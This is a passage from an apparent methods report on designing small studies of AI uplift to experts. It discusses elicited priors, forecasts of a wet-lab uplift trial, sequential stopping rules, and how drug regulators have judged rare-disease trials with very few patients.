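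Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, describe how 15 specialists met for two days to agree on a prior. They practised by guessing the share of pink blocks in a jar and watching the estimate change as volunteers drew samples. Each specialist then answered four questions about the drugs, and the group later agreed on joint answers:

| Question | Group's answer |
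| --- | --- |
| What is the most likely remission rate with the standard drug? | 70% |
| What rate are you 75% sure that the true rate exceeds? | 50% |
| How likely is it that the gentler drug has a higher remission rate? | 30% |
| How likely is it that its rate is more than 10 points lower? | 30% |

The answers about the standard drug determine one probability curve, and the answers about the gentler drug determine a second curve for the difference between the two drugs. Software drew each specialist's curves, and a statistician went through them with the specialist, who could change the answers. The group then discussed the answers, starting with the most extreme. Individual views had differed a lot, with one specialist putting the chance that the gentler drug was better at 63% and another at no more than 20%.

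The group's prior for the standard drug's remission rate was equivalent to data from only five patients, but its prior for the comparison was equivalent to data from 39 patients per arm. The specialists were about as sure of the comparison as if they had seen a randomized trial with 78 patients, nearly twice the size of the one they were planning, although no randomized trial had ever been done in children with this disease. They had been even surer until they saw the prior's effective sample size, which persuaded them to lower their certainty. Any team that elicits a prior should show experts its effective sample size.

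On the second day, the specialists considered a trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients, nearly all adults, with a related disease. They had to judge its relevance before they saw its results, so the results could not influence them. Based on their answers, the trial's 70 patients per arm counted as 12 patients for estimating the standard drug's remission rate and 9 per arm for comparing the two drugs. The final prior for the comparison held as much information as 48 patients per arm.

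With such a prior, the trial was very likely to agree with the specialists. It would recommend the gentler drug if the probability that this drug's remission rate was at most 10 percentage points lower exceeded 80%, and the prior already put this probability at 77%. If the true remission rates were 60% for the gentler drug and 70% for the other, exactly at the limit, the trial would recommend the gentler drug 29% of the time. Hampson and colleagues acknowledge this and call their methods "a last resort" for when researchers cannot recruit an adequate sample.

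*Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide* (2021) reports that the trial recruited 11 children. Four of six went into remission on the gentler drug and four of five on the standard one. One more remission in the group of six would have reversed the order. Combining these results with the prior gave estimates of 71% and 75%, while the prior's most likely values had been 71% and 74%. The 90% interval for the gentler drug narrowed from 45–85% to 51–83%. The published conclusion that the drugs have similar remission rates may well be correct, but it is mostly the specialists' opinion from before the trial, because 11 children were too few to test it.

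Uplift researchers could ask virologists the same four questions about scores with and without AI. But virologists are also the people an uplift study needs as participants, whereas the MYPAN specialists were not potential patients. If each session takes a day and a person's two scores correlate at 0.6, 15 virologists could each spend two days in a crossover with a minimum detectable effect of about 0.7 SD. That would usually be a better use of their time than a long meeting about what they expect.

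### How well did forecasters predict the Active Site trial?

A short survey takes much less time, and one for the Active Site trial offers a rare chance to compare forecasts of uplift with results. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what share of novices the respondents expected to complete all three core laboratory tasks:

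| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the observed success rates, and none of them was among the 15 most accurate respondents, judged on 12 questions. The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Experts may underestimate how hard a routine procedure is for a beginner.

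The survey is weaker evidence about who forecasts best. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found that none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in just over three-quarters of the samples. All the respondents also predicted the same trial, so a group that tends to give low forecasts would have looked skilful whether or not it understood the work better.

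The trial was also too small to show how wrong the forecasts of uplift were. With so few successes, the 95% intervals for the success rate run from about 2% to 15% in the internet arm and from 1% to 13% in the AI arm. The virologists' forecasts of 30% for the internet arm and 40% for the AI arm are far above these ranges. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet arm is well inside its range, and their 16% for the AI arm is slightly above. The superforecasters' numbers imply that AI doubles the success rate, which the trial does not rule out, because its interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

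A small study would have too little data to correct errors like the virologists'. Suppose a trial has ten people in its internet arm, the true success rate for such people is 6.6%, and the analyst uses the virologists' forecast of 30% as a prior worth 20 people. The estimated success rate would then average about 22%, more than three times the true rate. With the superforecasters' 8% as the prior, it would average 7.5%, but nobody could have known in advance which group to trust.

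Forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents took a second survey after learning the results. Their median forecast for the AI arm in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. A prior that narrow would carry as much weight as data from about 500 participants. It should be much wider, because the forecasters had just seen a trial with only 77 people in the AI arm and the repeat would use newer models. Parry and colleagues also note that AI models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

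Forecasts are more useful for planning a trial, where a wrong guess wastes effort but does not bias the result. Active Site's trial would have had about 85% power at the success rates it had planned for, but only about one in three at the 8% and 16% that superforecasters predicted. Surveying forecasters before the trial could have shown the team that completing all three tasks was too rare an outcome for a trial of that size.

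## Can a study stop early without misleading?

A study can stop early and still give reliable evidence if the team fixes the stopping rules in advance and uses an analysis that accounts for them. In this approach, called a sequential design, researchers analyse the results as they arrive. If AI has a large effect, adding one analysis halfway through a 24-expert study reduces the number of experts needed by two to five on average, and analysing the results after every expert can reduce it further. However, studies that stop early because they find a benefit tend to overestimate it, and many uplift studies are scheduled so that stopping early would not reduce the number of experts needed.

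### Why unplanned looks mislead

Suppose the agency tests its 40 virologists' scores after every eight people and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the AI model is useless, each test gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. The agency also stops at the first one, so later data can never correct it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the false-positive rates for equally spaced looks:

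| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The agency's five looks would raise its false-positive rate to 14%. Five tests on separate data would raise it to 23%, but these looks share most of their data. Informal looks also raise the rate, as when a researcher sees a nearly significant result and recruits six more people without correcting for the extra look.

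Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials in the 1970s. Of these, 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Boundaries for a study of 24 experts

Pocock's remedy is to use the same stricter significance level at every look. The level is 2.94% for two planned looks, 2.21% for three and 1.58% for five. He illustrated this with a lymphoma trial in which 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. A single test gives p = 0.04, but that is above the 1.58% level for five planned looks, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

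O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict early on and close to the usual 5% at the end. At look j of K, the estimate must exceed c × √(K/j) standard errors, where c is 1.98 for two looks and 2.00 for three. For a parallel-group study with 12 experts in each arm, the two methods require:

| Planned looks | Experts so far | Pocock level | Estimated effect needed | O'Brien–Fleming level | Estimated effect needed |
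| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 12 | 2.9% | 1.26 SD | 0.5% | 1.61 SD |
| Two | 24 | 2.9% | 0.89 SD | 4.8% | 0.81 SD |
| Three | 8 | 2.2% | 1.62 SD | 0.05% | 2.45 SD |
| Three | 16 | 2.2% | 1.14 SD | 1.4% | 1.23 SD |
| Three | 24 | 2.2% | 0.93 SD | 4.5% | 0.82 SD |

A single test at the end would need an estimated effect of at least 0.80 SD to reach significance. The effects in the table assume a known SD, so the analyst should compare the p-value from a t-test with the level shown. With eight experts, reaching the 0.05% level takes a difference of more than 4 SD, so a look at that point is almost useless. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) develops a test for samples this small.

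With 24 experts and a single test, the minimum detectable effect is 1.14 SD. If that is the true effect, adding a look after 12 experts changes the study as follows:

| Design | Chance of stopping after 12 | Average number of experts | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test at the end | None | 24 | 80% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two looks | 21% | 21.5 | 80% |
| Pocock, two looks | 42% | 19 | 76% |

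The Pocock design would need a maximum of about 27 experts to get back to 80% power. *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* (2021) found the same trade-off in simulations, where Pocock's method saved more participants and O'Brien–Fleming's had more power at the same sample size. For animal experiments, *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) recommends Pocock's method, which did better on an index that weighs evidence against the number of animals. That advice suits researchers who can order more animals, but a team that has found all 24 willing virologists cannot raise its maximum, so O'Brien–Fleming is usually the better choice.

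The Haybittle–Peto rule is even simpler. The study stops early only if an interim test gives p below 0.001, and the final test uses the ordinary 5% level. This raises the overall false-positive rate very slightly.

### Spending the false-positive rate

These boundaries assume equally spaced looks, but experts cancel and the halfway look may come after 10 people instead of 12. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 by treating the permitted false-positive rate, α, as a budget. A spending function states how much of it the study may have used once it has collected a fraction t of the planned data. For a two-sided test at α = 5%, two common functions are

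Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 4 − 4 × Φ(2.24/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. After 12 of 24 experts, the Pocock type has used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the O'Brien–Fleming type 0.3. If the look comes after 10 experts, the figures are 2.7 and 0.1. The rest is left for the final test.

The timing of a look must not depend on the results. A team that brings a look forward because the AI arm seems to be doing well loses the guarantee. The functions also only approximate the original boundaries, and *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that the approximation is less accurate when there are few looks. With two looks, for example, the original O'Brien–Fleming boundary spends 0.5 percentage points halfway, while the function spends 0.3. This difference does little harm because the total is still 5%.

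### Wald's test on paired comparisons

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the team checks the results after each expert finishes. Suppose the study is a crossover with two similar tasks, and a blinded grader picks the better of each expert's two pieces of work. If AI makes no difference, the AI-assisted work should win half the time. The team wants to distinguish this from a win rate of 80%, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

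After each comparison, the team adds the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is at an 80% win rate than at 50%:

win: ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47

loss: ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92

The study stops when the total reaches one of two limits:

AI helps: ln(0.80/0.05) = +2.77

no sufficient sign of help: ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56

The study ends if it opens with six straight wins, which bring the total to 2.82, or two straight losses, which bring it to −1.83. A loss moves the total almost exactly twice as far as a win, so the team can keep score by hand, adding one point for a win, subtracting two for a loss, and stopping at +6, or at −4 or below. For the first 37 comparisons, this gives the same decisions as the exact totals.

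A fixed design with similar error rates needs 18 experts and concludes that AI helps if at least 13 of them do better with it. Exact calculation gives:

| True win rate | Wald's test concludes that AI helps | Average number of experts | Fixed design with 18 experts concludes that AI helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.9% | 7.6 | 4.8% |
| 67% | 42% | 13.0 | 41% |
| 80% | 86% | 11.4 | 87% |

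On average, Wald's test needs less than two-thirds as many experts as the fixed study if the true win rate is 80%, and less than half as many if AI makes no difference. An individual study can still run longer than the fixed one. At an 80% win rate, 12% of studies need more than 18 experts and 5% need more than 24. A team with 24 experts should therefore state in advance that it will stop after the 24th without a conclusion if the total has reached neither limit.

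Wald's method was used for quality control during the Second World War but never became common in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because a trial could continue forever when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. In this example the worry is exaggerated, since even at a win rate of two in three the study needs only 13 experts on average.

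A more serious drawback is that the grader's verdict doesn't record how much better one piece of work was. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, an 80% win rate corresponds to an uplift of about 0.75 SD. An ordinary crossover using the full scores would need about 12 experts to detect this uplift with the same error rates, barely more than Wald's test needs on average when AI helps. In this example, Wald's test needs clearly fewer experts only when AI does not help. It suits work that graders can compare but not score reliably. It still requires the usual precautions against carryover.

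### Stopping on a Bayesian probability

A Bayesian team can stop when the posterior probability of a benefit is high enough. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, writes such a rule as

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. A team can also use the predictive probability, which is the chance that the study will succeed if it continues to its planned end. Suppose a study of 24 paired comparisons needs 17 wins for success, and the prior treats all win rates as equally likely. After 12 comparisons, the two probabilities are:

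| Wins in the first 12 | Posterior probability that AI helps | Predictive probability of 17 wins in 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 2% |
| 8 | 87% | 39% |
| 10 | 99% | 92% |

With eight wins, AI probably helps, but the study will probably not reach its standard of proof. The predictive probability, which is the chance that the completed study will reach that standard, is therefore more useful than the probability that AI helps for deciding whether to use another 12 experts. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) describes a breast cancer trial, CALGB 49907, that stopped at 633 patients instead of a possible 1,800 when the predictive probability of a meaningful answer passed 80%.

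Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian stopping rules need a correction for repeated looks at the data. Donald Berry argued in 1987 that they don't, because a posterior depends only on the data and the prior, not on when the researcher planned to look. Frank Harrell agrees. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports his objection that decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works, not a long-run false-positive rate. Jennison and Turnbull warned in 1990 that repeated Bayesian looks can still produce too many false positives.

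Checking the results of paired comparisons repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If the team tests only once, after 24 comparisons, and requires a posterior probability above 97.5% that the model helps, it will wrongly conclude 3% of the time that a useless model helps. If it checks after every comparison and stops as soon as the probability passes 97.5%, the rate is 10%. Raising the cutoff to 99% while still checking after every comparison lowers the rate to 4%.

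Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Repeated Bayesian Interim Analysis Consequence-Free?*, tried to settle the dispute on Bayesian terms. They simulated trials of up to 100 patients, with interim analyses after 40 and 70, and drew each trial's true effect from a known distribution. When the analyst's prior matched that distribution, the estimates stayed unbiased and the 95% intervals stayed correct despite the interim analyses. But the share of positive conclusions that were false rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. With a vague prior that didn't match, this share rose from 6.0% to 13.1%, and the intervals became slightly too optimistic.

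This result damages the Bayesian position less than it seems to. The rule in the main simulation stopped a trial once the posterior probability of a benefit passed 68.9%. Someone who accepts that standard accepts that up to 31% of positive conclusions may be false, and with the correct prior only 9.5% were. The posterior probabilities were still accurate. However, this defence requires a prior that matches reality, and researchers have little basis for choosing one when an AI model is new. The FDA draft also notes that the prior matters more at an early look, when there is little data. An uplift team that stops on a posterior probability should therefore simulate its rule for a model that provides no benefit and publish the false-positive rate.

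### Looking at any time

Anytime-valid methods control the false-positive rate however often the team checks the results, planned or not. Sokolova and Sokolov explain them as betting. A sceptic who thinks AI makes no difference offers fair odds on each comparison, and the team starts with $1. If the team bets as though the win rate were 80%, each win multiplies its money by 1.6 and each loss by 0.4. If the sceptic is right, the team gains nothing on average, and the chance of its money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality (1939). The amount of money is called an e-value, and the team can reject the sceptic's view at the 5% level whenever it reaches 20.

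These are the same calculations as in Wald's test, without the logarithms. The e-value needs seven straight wins instead of six, but the team can continue after a bad start, pause, or add experts it hadn't planned for. The bet still has to suit the true effect. If the true win rate is 60%, a team that bets on 80% will tend to lose its money, even though AI helps.

This freedom reduces power. In a simulated trial with 20 looks at the data, Sokolova and Sokolov found 86% power for an O'Brien–Fleming-type group-sequential boundary, 72% for e-values and 69% for a Bayesian rule calibrated to the same false-positive rate. When they monitored the data continuously, e-values had more power than the group-sequential boundary. Uncorrected methods had false-positive rates of 13% to 15%, against a target of 2.5%.

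A confidence sequence is the matching kind of interval. It has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every look simultaneously, whereas an ordinary interval has that chance at one planned look. The price is greater width. One common construction, tuned for 24 experts, compares with ordinary intervals as follows in a parallel-group study:

| Experts so far | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
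| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | ±1.13 SD | ±1.78 SD |
| 24 | ±0.80 SD | ±1.24 SD |

The team would need about 2.4 times as many experts to make the confidence sequence as narrow as the ordinary interval. For a small study with two or three looks, group-sequential boundaries require far fewer additional experts. Anytime-valid methods make sense when the final number of experts is unknown, or when several teams keep adding to the same dataset.

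### Why estimates are too large after an early stop

A study stops early for benefit only if its estimate is high at that point, and luck usually accounts for part of that. Suppose the true uplift is 1.14 SD and the team tests against the Pocock boundary after 12 and 24 experts. Studies that stop after 12 estimate 1.68 SD on average, which is almost 50% too high. Those that continue average 0.95 SD, and the average over all studies is 1.26 SD. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, studies stop early less often, but those that stop after 12 overestimate the uplift even more, averaging 1.94 SD.

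One correction finds the true effect for which the average estimate, over all studies with this design, would equal the reported one. If the study stops after 12 experts with an estimate of 1.5 SD, the corrected value is about 1.4 SD. A stricter correction averages only over studies that stop at the first look and gives about 0.3 SD. The gap between these values shows that a dozen experts can provide good evidence that an effect exists but little information about its size. The confidence interval must also be wider to account for repeated looks at the data. A simple method extends it 2.18 standard errors (the Pocock threshold) on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which gives 0.2 to 2.8 SD.

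The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, recommends planning such adjustments before the trial. If more data arrive after the decision to stop, it also recommends two analyses, one of the data available at the interim look and one of all the data. In an uplift study, experts already at work when the team decides to stop the study should finish, and their results will often lower an inflated estimate.

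### When stopping early saves nothing

Early stopping saves only sessions that have not yet begun. If a team books all its experts for the same week, every session will be over before anyone can analyse the first ones. Slow grading causes the same problem. Suppose a study has 24 virologists, four start each week, and graders need three weeks to score a protocol. By the time the team has results for the first 12, the other 12 have started. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) plans for this overrun. Its example, which would need 290 people without an interim analysis, assumes that by the time of that analysis, 75 people have enrolled beyond those it includes.

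If the developer replaces the AI model after 14 of 24 experts have taken part, the team can treat the 14 as the final sample and use whatever remains of its allowed false-positive rate to analyze their results, provided the timing of the replacement didn't depend on the results. But a parallel-group study with 14 people has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.5 SD. If a replacement seems likely, planning a short study is safer than planning a long one with an option to stop early.

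Looking at results early can also change how people behave. Experts who hear that AI seems to help may put less effort into working without it, and those who hear a discouraging result may drop out. Pocock therefore advised keeping interim results partly secret. In a small uplift study, one statistician outside the team can run the analysis and report only whether to continue.

Early stopping is most useful when experts work one after another and graders score each piece within a day or two. Experts the team doesn't need can then join the study of the next model without having seen the tasks.

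### Stopping for futility does not show that uplift is absent

A study stops for futility when continuing is unlikely to demonstrate a benefit. That depends on the study as well as the AI model. With six wins in the first 12 paired comparisons, the chance of reaching 17 in 24 is 2%, so stopping is sensible. But the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from 21% to 79%, so AI could still be helping a large majority of experts. The two straight losses that end Wald's test are even weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a win rate of up to 78% at the one-sided 95% level.

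An inconclusive drug trial usually means that the company cannot sell the drug. But in a safety test, a developer may want to report that its model gives no uplift, and a futility stop lets it do so with half the data. To support that claim, the whole confidence interval has to lie below an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would still be unimportant. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a futility rule that meets this standard by stopping the study only when the upper end of a confidence sequence falls below the smallest effect that matters. With a few dozen experts, such a rule will rarely stop a study early, because showing that an effect is small takes more data than giving up on finding a large one.

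The FDA's draft guidance on adaptive designs generally recommends non-binding futility rules, which a team may ignore without raising its false-positive rate. An agency worried about misuse could therefore let the remaining experts finish even when the study can no longer show a significant benefit. Each expert's result narrows the range of uplift the model might provide.

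## How do drug regulators judge trials with very few patients?

Drug regulators hold rare-disease drugs to the same legal standard as other drugs but accept a wider range of evidence. The FDA has approved a drug after a trial with four patients and refused one whose trial had more than 200. Trial size matters less than how predictable the course of the untreated disease is, how far patients on the drug depart from it, and how well researchers understand why.

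### Orphan status does not lower the standard of proof

In the United States, a drug can get orphan status if the disease it treats affects fewer than 200,000 people there. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives the developer tax credits, a waiver of the application fee and seven years of exclusive marketing rights. The European Union sets the limit at 5 in 10,000 people and grants ten years of exclusivity. These incentives make small markets more attractive to companies but don't change what a company has to prove.

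US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that any new drug works. The FDA traditionally took "investigations" to mean two trials. If each has a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%, a useless drug would succeed in both only about once in 1,600 attempts. Since 1997, the law has also allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory results showing that the drug corrects the cause of the disease. Companies can use this option for common diseases too, but they need it more for rare ones.

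The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes the same position in its *Guideline on Clinical Trials in Small Populations* (2006), which it still lists as current. It judges these applications by the same standards as those for other drugs, but takes limits on recruitment into account. A company must justify each departure from the usual rules, and orphan status alone is not enough. According to the EMA, most applications for orphan drugs are based on ordinary randomized trials.

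### What regulators accept when patients are few

The EMA guideline covers three situations. In the first, a randomized trial is feasible but will give a less clear answer than usual. In the second, a randomized trial will have very low power, but the EMA thinks it may still be better than no controlled trial if the drug has an important effect. In the third, a randomized trial is impossible, and the company has only a series of treated patients or even single case reports. The EMA will consider such reports, but it wants companies to plan them in advance and collect the data in a standard way.

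Much of the EMA's statistical advice covers methods that also suit uplift studies, including graded outcomes, baseline adjustment, multiple raters and sequential designs. When there are few patients, the EMA wants the most efficient model available, even though a tiny dataset may seem to call for a simple analysis. It then wants planned alternative analyses to check whether the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions.

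An external control is a comparison group from outside the study, such as earlier patients. The EMA accepts one only in exceptional circumstances, and it accepts a study with no control data at all only if doctors know the natural course of the disease very well. The FDA wrote in a 2023 draft guidance that externally controlled trials are often unlikely to demonstrate effectiveness credibly, however rare the disease.

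The two groups can differ in many ways unrelated to the drug. Recent patients may have had better care or an earlier diagnosis, and their doctors may score symptoms differently. The starting point for follow-up can also create a false benefit. If the records follow untreated patients from diagnosis, but the treated patients joined the trial a year after diagnosis, the treated group excludes everyone who died in that first year.

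Regulators accept crossover trials. The EMA also describes the n-of-1 trial, in which a single patient switches repeatedly between treatments in random order. Researchers can combine the results of many such trials. The EMA considers n-of-1 trials most useful for fast-acting drugs that relieve symptoms, in diseases that soon return to a stable baseline.

In a randomized-withdrawal trial, every patient first takes the drug, then a randomly chosen half switch to placebo. Researchers compare how much each group worsens. Patients spend little time without treatment, which makes the trial easier to accept. In 2018, the FDA approved amifampridine for Lambert–Eaton syndrome, a rare disease that causes muscle weakness, after two such trials with 38 and 26 patients. The design works only if the benefit fades quickly when patients stop taking the drug. The patients who reach the randomized stage also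 tend to be those who tolerate the drug and seem to benefit from it, so the effect may be smaller in patients who are new to it.

A surrogate outcome is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. The EMA allows surrogates when the real outcome would take unreasonably long to observe, but warns that they may make it impossible to tell how large the benefit is. In the United States, surrogates are the usual basis for accelerated approval, a pathway the FDA created in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic and Congress wrote into law in 2012, according to BioSpace. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm that benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the company doesn't.

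When nobody knows which symptom a drug will improve, the EMA accepts that naming one primary outcome in advance may be too conservative. The company can then report every sensible outcome, and the EMA may approve the drug if the data are compelling as a whole. This gives the company some of the freedom to pick favourable results that preregistration is meant to remove. The EMA still asks companies to rank the outcomes as far as they can.

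### The FDA's rules in late 2026

The FDA has recently published several documents on small trials:

| Document | Status | Main concession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare Disease Evidence Principles | Proposed process, announced September 2025 | One trial without a control arm, plus strong confirmatory evidence |
| ICH E20 on adaptive designs | Draft published in 2025 | Planned changes during a trial, including early stopping |
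| Guidance on Bayesian methods | Draft, January 2026 | Conclusions that rest partly on earlier data |
| Plausible-mechanism framework | Draft, February 2026 | Approval of individualized genetic therapies without a randomized trial |
| Rare Disease Framework Initiative | Open for comments until 11 December 2026 | Still undecided |

The narrowest of these is the FDA's *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)*, named after the agency's centres for drugs and biological products. It covers rapidly worsening diseases that are caused mainly by an inborn genetic defect, have no adequate alternative treatment and generally affect fewer than 1,000 patients in the United States. The drug must correct the gene or replace the missing protein. The FDA expects that one trial, possibly with a single arm, can be enough if other data strongly support it. These data can include a demonstrated effect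 on the disease process, animal models, case reports and natural-history studies, which record how the disease develops in untreated people. Agreeing to a trial's design does not commit the FDA to approving the drug.

The law firm Cooley (2025) concluded that the process gives companies more certainty but is "not a game-changer", because the FDA already had this flexibility. In a post quoted in BioSpace's *'All Wrapper, No Gift'*, Paul Kim, an adviser at the National Organization for Rare Disorders, called it merely a restatement of current practice. Both descriptions are consistent with the FDA's approval of the drug cerliponase alfa on this kind of evidence eight years earlier.

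The draft on Bayesian methods describes several ways to set the standard for success. If a company uses Bayesian calculations only to run a complicated adaptive trial, the FDA suggests keeping the one-sided false-positive rate at 2.5%. If the prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence, the agency and the company can instead agree to judge success directly by the posterior probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, for example, the FDA has to decide whether a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough for that disease. A third approach weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

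Companies that borrow earlier data have to explain why they need the data, why the data are relevant and how strongly they affect the result. The FDA also mentions sceptical priors, which make large effects harder to establish in fields where similar drugs have failed. Its example of successful borrowing is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. The main analysis of the final trial included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. Borrowing from such a trial is much safer than borrowing data on a different drug or from patients who were never in a trial.

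The plausible-mechanism framework goes furthest in accommodating small trials, since it is for treatments tailored to very few people, sometimes to one. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) covers genetic diseases with a known biological cause. According to PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026), a company has to identify the abnormality, show that the therapy acts on it, and compare treated patients against good records of the untreated disease. AJMC (2026) reports that the results must still be robust enough to rule out chance.

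FDA officials first set out the plausible-mechanism framework in a journal article in November 2025 (Ropes & Gray, 2026). In July 2026, the agency's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, backtracked on policies that his predecessor had announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). The framework had become a draft guidance by then, and the trade association MichBio still described it as one on 30 October (*FDA's Rare Disease Framework*).

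### Two approvals against a predictable course

In 2015, the FDA gave full approval to uridine triacetate, a treatment for hereditary orotic aciduria, after a main trial with four patients and no control group. Doctors have described only about 20 people with the disease. These patients cannot make enough uridine, a building block of genetic material, and develop anaemia and other problems. Uridine triacetate supplies it. The trial patients, aged 3 to 19, took the drug for six weeks. Three switched from ordinary uridine, and one had been untreated. The trial tracked a blood measure chosen in advance for each patient, and the FDA judged these measures stable in all four after six weeks and again after six months.

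The trial had four patients, far too few to establish that an unknown drug works. But it mainly had to show that a new form of a known remedy had the same effect, because doctors had reported for decades that patients improved on uridine and got worse when they stopped or took less. Those reports were the confirmatory evidence, and they carried more weight than the trial.

Cerliponase alfa treats CLN2 disease, in which a missing enzyme causes children to lose speech and movement, usually from about the age of three. The drug replaces the enzyme through a device implanted in the head. Children in a placebo group would have needed the same surgery and would have deteriorated without treatment. The FDA instead compared 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from a natural-history database. Over 96 weeks, 21 of the 22 treated children (95%) avoided both a lasting two-point decline in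 their movement score and a complete loss of movement, compared with 21 of the 42 untreated children (50%).

The untreated group would have to be a very poor comparison to explain this gap. If each treated child had a 50% probability of avoiding decline without the drug, at least 21 of 22 would do so in about one in 180,000 trials. Even if the treated children were much healthier than the untreated group and the probability was 75%, this would happen in only 1.5% of trials. Chance would be a plausible explanation at the usual one-sided 5% level only if the probability were about 80% or higher.

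The FDA still adjusted the comparison with the external control for age, genotype and initial walking ability, and it relied on the movement score because the language scores were harder to compare between the two groups. It therefore approved the treatment in 2017 only for slowing the loss of walking. The agency also required the company to follow patients for at least ten years to assess safety. In 2024, after a further study that included younger children, it extended the approval to children under three.

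### Eteplirsen and a dispute inside the FDA

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. The drug eteplirsen makes cells skip a faulty section of the genetic instructions so they can produce a shortened version of the protein. It can help only about 13% of patients. Its developer, Sarepta, randomized 12 boys to a low dose, a high dose or placebo, with four in each group. After 24 weeks, all 12 received the drug.

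The placebo comparison showed no convincing benefit in walking. Sarepta then compared the boys with 13 untreated patients from registries. Mendell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Longitudinal effect of eteplirsen versus historical control on ambulation in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* that after three years, the treated boys could walk 151 metres further in six minutes than the untreated patients. The difference is large, but the walking test depends on effort, and the boys and their families knew they were getting the drug, so they may have tried harder than patients in a registry. The disease also progresses at very different speeds from one boy to the next.

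An FDA advisory committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the eteplirsen trial did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. It also voted 7 to 6 against accepting dystrophin as a basis for accelerated approval. In a second study, biopsies from 12 boys showed that average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. The agency's reviewers recommended refusal. Janet Woodcock, who headed its drug centre, overruled them because she considered even this small increase reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed and warned against approving a "scientifically elegant placebo". The commissioner deferred to Woodcock, and the drug received accelerated approval in September 2016.

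The EMA refused eteplirsen in 2018. It objected that the placebo comparison lasted only 24 weeks and found no meaningful difference, and that the comparison with earlier patients was unsatisfactory. In the United States, Sarepta had to run a confirmatory trial with results due by 2021, but the trial only started in 2020. In November 2025, the company reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two related drugs in 225 boys had missed its primary outcome. Both drugs had received accelerated approval for the same kind of increase in dystrophin. The result weakens the argument that a slight rise in dystrophin predicts a useful benefit, though it does not prove that eteplirsen fails.

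### Elamipretide and a crossover that missed

Barth syndrome weakens the heart and muscles, and about 150 people in the United States have it. The drug elamipretide is meant to stabilize the membranes of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Its developer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, tested it in a crossover trial with 12 patients, who took the drug and a placebo for 12 weeks each, with four weeks in between. Neither walking distance nor fatigue, the two primary outcomes, improved significantly. With only 12 patients, even a crossover trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

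Ten patients then kept taking the drug in an extension of the trial. After 36 weeks, those still enrolled could walk about 96 metres further than at the start, and a comparison with untreated patients also favored the drug. As with eteplirsen, everyone knew who was being treated, but in October 2024 an advisory committee still voted 10 to 6 that elamipretide was effective.

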